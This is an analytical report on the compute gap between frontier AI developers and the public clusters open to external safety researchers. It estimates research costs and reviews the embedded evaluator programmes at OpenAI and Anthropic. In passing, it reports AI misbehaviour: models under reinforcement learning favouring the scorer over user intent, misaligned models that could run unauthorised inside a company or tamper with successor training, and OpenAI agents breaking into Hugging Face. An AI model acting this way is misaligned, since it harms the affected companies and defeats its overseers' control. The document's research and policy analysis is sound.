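| Leading company machines and leading public machines | 2.7 and 1.9 | 2 years |
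| All company clusters and all public clusters | 2.7 and 1.8 | 21 months |
| The world's AI compute and all public clusters | 3.3 and 1.8 | 14 months |
| OpenAI and leading public machines | 4 and 1.9 | 11 months |
| OpenAI and a pool that does not grow | 4 and 1 | 6 months |

The third row helps to explain the fourth. A company that only kept its share of the world's AI compute would still double its lead over the public sector about every fourteen months. Much of OpenAI's lead therefore comes from the growth of the whole industry, and the rest comes from OpenAI's rising share of that compute.

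The two-year doubling time is fairly uncertain. If company machines grew at the lowest rate in their interval and public ones at the highest rate in theirs, the gap would take more than five years to double. With the opposite combination, it would take fourteen months. Both combinations are unlikely, but even small changes in the growth rates can change the doubling time considerably.

The rate of 2.7 may also be out of date. Pilz and colleagues extended their trend for all leading machines and projected that the largest would have about 500,000 H100e in June 2026. Epoch AI's figures for SpaceX imply that Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million by then, more than five times as much as the largest machine of March 2025. The gap between the largest private and public machines has probably been widening faster than the dataset suggests, although one company's building programme is not enough to establish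 a trend.

Industry and academia have also diverged in the number of notable models they produce. Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, chosen for advances in performance, historical importance or citations. Stanford HAI counted 87 from industry in 2025 and one from academia, plus five collaborations between them. This is only indirect evidence about safety research, because most safety researchers do not need to train a notable model.

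### Testing the result

OpenAI uses about half of its compute to serve customers, and its total compute is an estimate, so the next table shows the ratios for the end of 2025 with different figures for OpenAI's compute. The table also adds two larger public machines, JUPITER and El Capitan. JUPITER, the EU's largest, has about 24,000 H100e. El Capitan is larger, but outside researchers cannot apply to use it through INCITE.

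| OpenAI's compute | CAIS cluster | Isambard-AI | JUPITER | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate (1,743,000) | 21,600 | 320 | 73 | 40 |
| Top of the 90% interval (2,185,000) | 27,100 | 400 | 91 | 50 |
| Bottom of the 90% interval (1,251,000) | 15,500 | 230 | 52 | 28 |
| R&D only, central estimate (900,000) | 11,100 | 165 | 38 | 20 |
| R&D only, half of the bottom figure (626,000) | 7,800 | 115 | 26 | 14 |

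OpenAI remains ahead in every test. Even in the last row, its R&D compute is fourteen times the full capacity of El Capitan, and no safety researcher has the use of an entire public machine. The five developers together also remain far ahead. If all five were at the bottom of their intervals at once, which is very unlikely, they would still have had about 780 times as much compute as Isambard-AI.

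The size of the lead depends far more on the choice of public pool than on the uncertainty about OpenAI's compute. Using the bottom of the interval for OpenAI instead of the top cuts each ratio by less than half. Replacing the CAIS cluster with El Capitan cuts the ratio by a factor of more than 500. A figure such as "20,000 times" therefore means little unless the reader knows which pool it uses, since El Capitan gives "40 times" for the same year.

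It is harder to test how fast the gap has grown. OpenAI gave a higher share of its compute to R&D in 2024 than in 2025, so its R&D compute grew more slowly than its fleet. The 2024 share is uncertain, but even if all 384,000 H100e had gone to R&D that year, the rise to 900,000 would be 2.3-fold, still faster than the public sector's usual 1.9-fold. The real increase must have been larger, because OpenAI also used some of its 2024 compute to run ChatGPT.

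Errors in the estimates could also exaggerate the growth. If OpenAI's fleet was at the top of its interval for 2024 and the bottom of its interval for 2025, it grew only 2.6-fold in 2025. Epoch AI's alternative estimates from cloud bills have wider intervals, and the same calculation gives growth of 1.5-fold, slower than the public sector's trend.

This last result is hard to believe, because it would require OpenAI's own power figures to be badly wrong.

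The gap grows more slowly if OpenAI is compared with the largest public machine at each date. OpenAI's fleet was about fourteen times the size of Frontier at the end of 2023 and forty times the size of El Capitan at the end of 2025, assuming El Capitan was still the largest, so the ratio doubled about every sixteen months. Measured by 16-bit speed, Frontier counts for twice as much, so the ratio starts at seven and doubles about every ten months.

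The gap between OpenAI and the largest public machines therefore widened on every plausible reading of the evidence. The eleven-month doubling time is much less certain, and ten to eighteen months is a more reasonable range. Britain's public pool, however, did not fall further behind in 2025.

### Whether announced machines would change the trend

Britain has promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Over five or six years from January 2025, that means growth of 1.6-fold to 1.8-fold a year, no faster than the 1.8-fold a year at which all public clusters were already growing. If Britain meets its target exactly, it will keep up with other public clusters but fall further behind any developer that more than doubles its compute each year.

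Most of the other announced machines are small compared with what the developers have. Horizon, in Texas, should have at most about 1% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's table also includes a planned national supercomputer in South Korea with 8,800 GPUs, about half the highest estimate for Horizon.

The same table lists a private data centre planned for South Korea in 2028, with up to three gigawatts of power. Epoch AI very roughly estimates its capacity at 5.1 million H100e, nearly 600 times that of the public machine. Companies may delay or abandon such plans, and Epoch AI recorded these by September 2025, so the comparison shows only the rough scale on which each sector is planning.

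The EU's proposed gigafactories are the main exception among the public plans considered here. Each would have 100,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100e if they were GB200-class GPUs. That is more than five times the computing power of El Capitan. Together, the five would have about 1.25 million H100e, or 70% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

If the gigafactories open soon, they could narrow the gap between the developers and Europe's publicly funded machines for a year or two, much as Isambard-AI did in Britain. They would help researchers less if companies used most of the capacity. It is also unclear whether they would count as public, because Pilz and colleagues classify a company's machine as mixed when a government pays for more than a quarter of it.

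A slowdown among the developers might change the trend more. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to grow about fourfold again that year, but doubted that this pace could last long. If the two had a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it each year while the total only tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

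A lack of money may limit this growth sooner. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the developers can take little more compute from other users, fourfold growth would require that spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Even if growth in OpenAI's compute slowed to threefold a year and the leading public machines kept to their 1.9-fold annual trend, the ratio between them would still double every eighteen months. The ratio would fall only if developers slowed to less than half their present growth rate, or if governments built much faster than they have since 2019.

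None of the announced machines is known to have time reserved for safety research, so the gap in reserved compute depends mostly on decisions by a few funders. In 2023, OpenAI had 1,300 times as much compute as the CAIS cluster. Safety researchers would have needed about 1,370 H100s at the end of 2025 to restore that ratio. That is a third more than the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative provides for biology, and renting them would cost $24 to $42 million a year at 2026 prices. If OpenAI reaches the equivalent of five million H100s in December 2026, the same ratio would require about 3,900 H100s, which would cost $69 to $120 million a year to rent.

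## What external safety researchers can do with this compute

Safety experiments can take anywhere from a few hours on one H100 to millions of H100-hours, so the developers' lead in compute puts some research out of outsiders' reach and barely affects the rest. The compute needed depends largely on whether researchers query a model, read its internal calculations, fine-tune it, train one from scratch, or study reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the score of each attempt.

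The table gives an example of each and assumes 40% utilisation for training. Text is usually measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The last column is generous because a typical university researcher has four GPUs, but they are seldom H100s.

| Kind of research | Example | H100-hours | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | Writing six attacks on a web browser | Unknown (about $6,000) | None, if a company runs the model |
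| Reading internals | Keeping a one-trillion-parameter model loaded for a week | 2,700 | Does not fit |
| Fine-tuning | Retraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens | 9 | 2 hours |
| Training from scratch | Training a 7-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens | 29,500 | 307 days |
| Reinforcement learning at frontier scale | A tenth of the computation used to train GPT-5 | 4.6 million | 132 years |

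### Querying models and reading their internals

Querying a model needs the least hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote attacks on the Firefox browser. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Few funded research groups would struggle to pay the total of about $6,000. They would also need someone who can tell whether an attack works, and a model whose owner allows such experiments.

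To read a model's internals, researchers need the whole model in GPU memory:

Memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a one-trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them. Sixteen is more realistic, because servers usually hold eight GPUs and the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. At 16 bits per parameter, the minimum is 25. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar figure of about 1,000 gigabytes for a 530-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

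Renting sixteen H100s for a week would cost $5,400 to $9,400 at 2026 prices. Many projects could afford that, but all the GPUs have to be available at the same time. Four H100s have 320 gigabytes of memory in total, so they could hold at most 160 billion parameters at 16 bits, with no room to spare. A Gateway award on Isambard-AI would suit this work better. Three Isambard-AI servers, with twelve GPUs in total, could hold the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, and 10,000 GPU-hours would keep them running for 35 days.

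### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

The computation needed to train a model is roughly:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

*Deep Ignorance*, a study of removing dangerous material from training data, used both training and fine-tuning. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They then attacked the finished models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed.

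By the formula, the longest attack takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about nine H100-hours, which would cost $17 to $30. The filtered models resisted these attacks more than ten times as well as models with earlier defences added after training. But the filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt.

Training each model took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 H100s. The study reports 56% utilisation, but that figure also counts the work of recalculating intermediate results to save memory. Utilisation was 41% when counting only the 2.3 × 10²² FLOP that the formula gives, so 40% seems a realistic assumption for a well-run external project.

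A $476,000 compute contract covered all the training runs. At 2026 prices, that amount would pay for about 9 to 15 full runs. Because of the limited budget, the researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it got about half the questions right on a multiple-choice biology test, and kept the remaining compute for the filtered versions.

The unfiltered model scored 53% on the test, and the most strictly filtered model scored 40%. Guessing would score 25%. Almost a third of the questions could be answered from the answer options alone. On the other questions, the scores were 43% and 35%, a smaller but still clear difference.

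A larger project would be a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens:

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP

An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run takes 29,500 H100-hours, which would cost $59,000 to $103,000 to rent. It would take 307 days on four H100s, or 5.4 hours on all of Isambard-AI. A fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could do the same amount of computation in about a minute, although this run could not be spread over so many chips.

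An experiment that compared ten such models would take almost 300,000 H100-hours. This is well within the largest open access award on Isambard-AI but far beyond a Gateway award.

Fine-tuning a very large model takes little computation but a lot of memory. Standard methods store about 16 bytes per parameter during training, so a trillion-parameter model would need at least 200 H100s. Researchers can avoid most of this memory use by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the originals unchanged, but then they can't study everything that full fine-tuning might change.

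### Reinforcement learning at frontier scale

Developers do not publish how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning for each model, so outsiders can only guess. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but calls the figure speculative. If a tenth of that went to reinforcement learning, that stage would take 4.6 million H100-hours. Isambard-AI would need 35 days to do it with no other users, and the largest open access award would cover less than a third of the hours. The chips that OpenAI had for R&D at the end of 2025 could do the same work in about five hours.

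External researchers would also need thousands of suitable tasks and a reliable way to score them. No external group appears to have published a safety study of reinforcement learning at this scale that used only its own compute.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers' intentions, has done such work with OpenAI's help, for example. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this earlier work, which found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the scoring program rewards over what the user asked for. An outsider who sees only the finished model cannot follow that change.

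### Sharing one copy of a model

Researchers who use the National Deep Inference Fabric share running models, which can save a lot of compute. If fifty groups each loaded their own copy of a trillion-parameter model, they would use 800 H100s. If they shared one copy, sixteen H100s might be enough, because each group probably spends much more time writing code and studying results than running the model.

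To use the service, a researcher writes ordinary code that specifies which internal values to read or change. A program called NNsight records these instructions and sends them to the GPUs running the model. Each GPU carries out the instructions for its part of the model, and the service returns only the values the researcher asked to keep.

In one example, a few lines of code raise the activity of three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model, so that it outputs "lie" instead of "truth". The code for a much larger model would look almost the same. On an ordinary supercomputer, the researcher would also have to work out how to divide the model among the GPUs.

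Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service partly because researchers were studying weak models even when better ones were available. They examined 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

A 2024 survey suggests that researchers may use small models because of engineering and infrastructure problems. That is plausible, but they may also choose small models because these are easier to understand. Current papers may use better models.

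The operators of a shared service choose which models to load, and they can only load models whose parameters they have. Users can make small changes to a model, but they cannot use the service to train a large one from scratch.

### Compute, access or people

Researchers disagree about what holds safety research back. Gil and Jha come closest to saying it is compute. Their workshop concluded that national investment in AI research resources had been too low, and that the resources available were influencing which topics academics chose. They were discussing AI research in general, but Jan Leike made a similar complaint about safety research at OpenAI.

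The workshop also found problems that more chips would not solve. Researchers usually have to say in advance what they will do with computing time and what they expect to find, which is hard for exploratory work. Many academic projects need only a small or medium amount of compute, so the effort of applying for it can outweigh the benefit.

There is better evidence that compute matters most for companies. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho argues that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that better methods and copying from rivals probably can't make up for having a tenth as much compute. But safety researchers don't have to build the best model, because they can study one that somebody else paid to train.

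Apollo Research thinks access is the main problem, at least for testing frontier models. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often seen a model only shortly before its release, when the company may already have been using it internally for months. In that time, a misaligned model could have started running without permission inside the company or tampered with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't learn from the model alone.

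Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it has become one of OpenAI's evaluators. The argument is still convincing for the risks it covers, because outsiders cannot get an unreleased model, or the records of how a company used it, by renting compute. It is weaker for research on open-weight models, where researchers already have the parameters.

Skilled people may be scarcer than chips or access. The AI researchers whom Gelles and colleagues surveyed were more worried about talent and data than about compute. AI safety would be a small field even with a few thousand people. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a film's claim that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, which looks too low because the Center for AI Safety's cluster alone had supported about 350 researchers by the end of 2024.

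A shortage of people's time can matter more than a shortage of compute, as one investigation shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with a researcher from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had only six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More compute would have let the investigators run more agents, but someone would still have had to check the results.

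People disagree partly because they have different kinds of research in mind. Compute clearly matters most to researchers who want to train models from scratch, and access to those who want to know what happened inside OpenAI. A few dozen GPUs and a good engineer would remove most of the difficulty of experimenting on open-weight models.

### Whether results transfer to frontier models

Many researchers avoid both limits by working on small or open-weight models and assuming that the results also apply to larger ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues test models with 6.9 billion parameters and call filtering training data a promising defence for open-weight systems in general. They may well be right, but much larger models might infer some of the removed knowledge from the rest of their training data.

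The case for doing safety research on open-weight models has become fairly strong. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. A safety project often takes longer than four months from first experiment to publication, so by the time a paper on a closed model is published, open-weight models may already have caught up with that model.

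Even researchers with a single consumer GPU benefit from this. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such a GPU matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

But the lag is an average over many tests, and it is longer in some areas that matter for safety. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Developers of open-weight models may also tune them to do well on public tests, which would make the average lag look shorter than it is. Two models with the same score can also have different flaws, because their developers trained them differently.

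It is harder to say how well results transfer between models of different sizes. Ho compares DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, with smaller models trained on its answers. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 97% for DeepSeek-R1. On harder competition problems, it scored 29%, compared with 80% for DeepSeek-R1. A researcher who used only the standard test would conclude that size made little difference.

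Safety findings from small models may or may not hold for larger ones. Zou, Wang and colleagues developed their attacks on small open-weight models and found that some also worked on GPT-4. But a small model may be unable to deceive anyone over a long task because it cannot do the task, so a researcher who finds no deception in it learns little about a larger model. Small models are therefore better for finding problems and developing methods than for showing that a frontier model is safe.

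This approach also depends on companies continuing to release their best open models. Ho notes that Meta, once a strong supporter of open models, seemed to be backing away from them in 2026, and that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases.

### Which findings outsiders can repeat

Outsiders can most easily check a developer's claim about how a released model behaves. They can run the same prompts if the developer publishes them and keeps the model available. Claims about a training method are harder to check because outsiders usually have to test the method on a different model.

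O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested synthetic document training at scale. In this method, researchers add artificial texts to a model's training data. They were following earlier work by Anthropic's alignment team, but reported negative results. The method may be less reliable than it seemed, or it may need a different model or different texts. They could not find out which by repeating Anthropic's experiment exactly, because they did not have Anthropic's model.

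External researchers cannot study the internals of a closed model unless the developer grants access, although they can look for similar patterns in an open-weight one. They also cannot realistically repeat a frontier training run. A run the size of GPT-5's would occupy all of Isambard-AI for almost a year at 40% utilisation, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate, and researchers would also need the developer's data and code.

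### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman then made the same promise for OpenAI. These embedded evaluators could study unreleased models without needing millions of GPU-hours of their own.

Anthropic started giving METR such access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions.

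Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR is free to criticise publicly. Some other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

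OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
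- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds.

METR's task matters most to the compute problem, because no outside group could afford to do such a run itself. OpenAI says the assessors can use some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Neither company appears to have published how much computing time its evaluators get. Without enough computing time, evaluators could read the records of a training run but could not test their own explanations by changing something and training again.

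The OpenAI arrangement is much narrower than employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, or two person-years. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

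Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's September commitment. That seems a fair reading of the terms. However, Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers should be able to judge how much its findings cover.

Even with full access, embedded evaluators would not replace outside researchers who have their own compute. At most a few dozen people can work this way, on questions agreed with the company. Nobody else can repeat their experiments, because the models and data stay inside the company. Embedded evaluators also have little opportunity to try a different way of building a safer model, which may take years and fail.

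Money is another difficulty. Anthropic pays directly for the work of Accenture, a consulting firm that is also its business partner. The nonprofits Anthropic has approached about pilots would use their own funds. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

### One per cent of the developers' compute

One proposal is that the developers close part of the gap by giving outsiders a fixed share of their compute. One per cent of the five developers' total at the end of 2025 was about 61,000 H100e, or eleven times the compute of Isambard-AI. Renting that many H100s for a year would cost $1.1 to $1.9 billion at 2026 prices. Eleven machines at Isambard-AI's price would cost at least £3.3 billion for five to six years of service.

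External researchers could use only a small fraction of these 61,000 H100s for small experiments. Anthropic's research fellows can rent about ten H100s each with their monthly allowance. At that rate, 61,000 would be enough for 6,100 people. A tenth of one per cent would supply about 600 people, which may be closer to the number who could make good use of it now. A funder who wants more small projects should therefore spend some of the money on salaries and engineers.

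The stronger argument for a full one per cent is that it would allow large experiments. Running together, 61,000 H100s could train the 7-billion-parameter model in about half an hour. In about a month, they could do as much computation as GPT-5's training required, again on Epoch AI's speculative estimate. Outsiders could then study how a model changes during a frontier-scale run, and repeat the run with one thing altered.

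That would require most of the chips to be in one place. If each developer gave one per cent of its own fleet, researchers would get five separate pools with several kinds of chips, from about 6,000 H100e at SpaceXAI to 17,000 at OpenAI. Each pool would still be larger than Isambard-AI, but the developers would control access, which creates the same risk of dependence as donated credits. If the developers paid into an independent fund instead, researchers would avoid that dependence, but the fund would pay more for each hour of compute than the developers do.

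The terms would also have to specify which compute the percentage applies to, and on what date. At the end of 2025, one per cent of OpenAI's whole fleet would have been 17,000 H100e, or 9,000 if only R&D compute counted. If the fleet reaches five million H100e in December 2026, one per cent would be 50,000, nearly as much as all five developers together would have given a year earlier.
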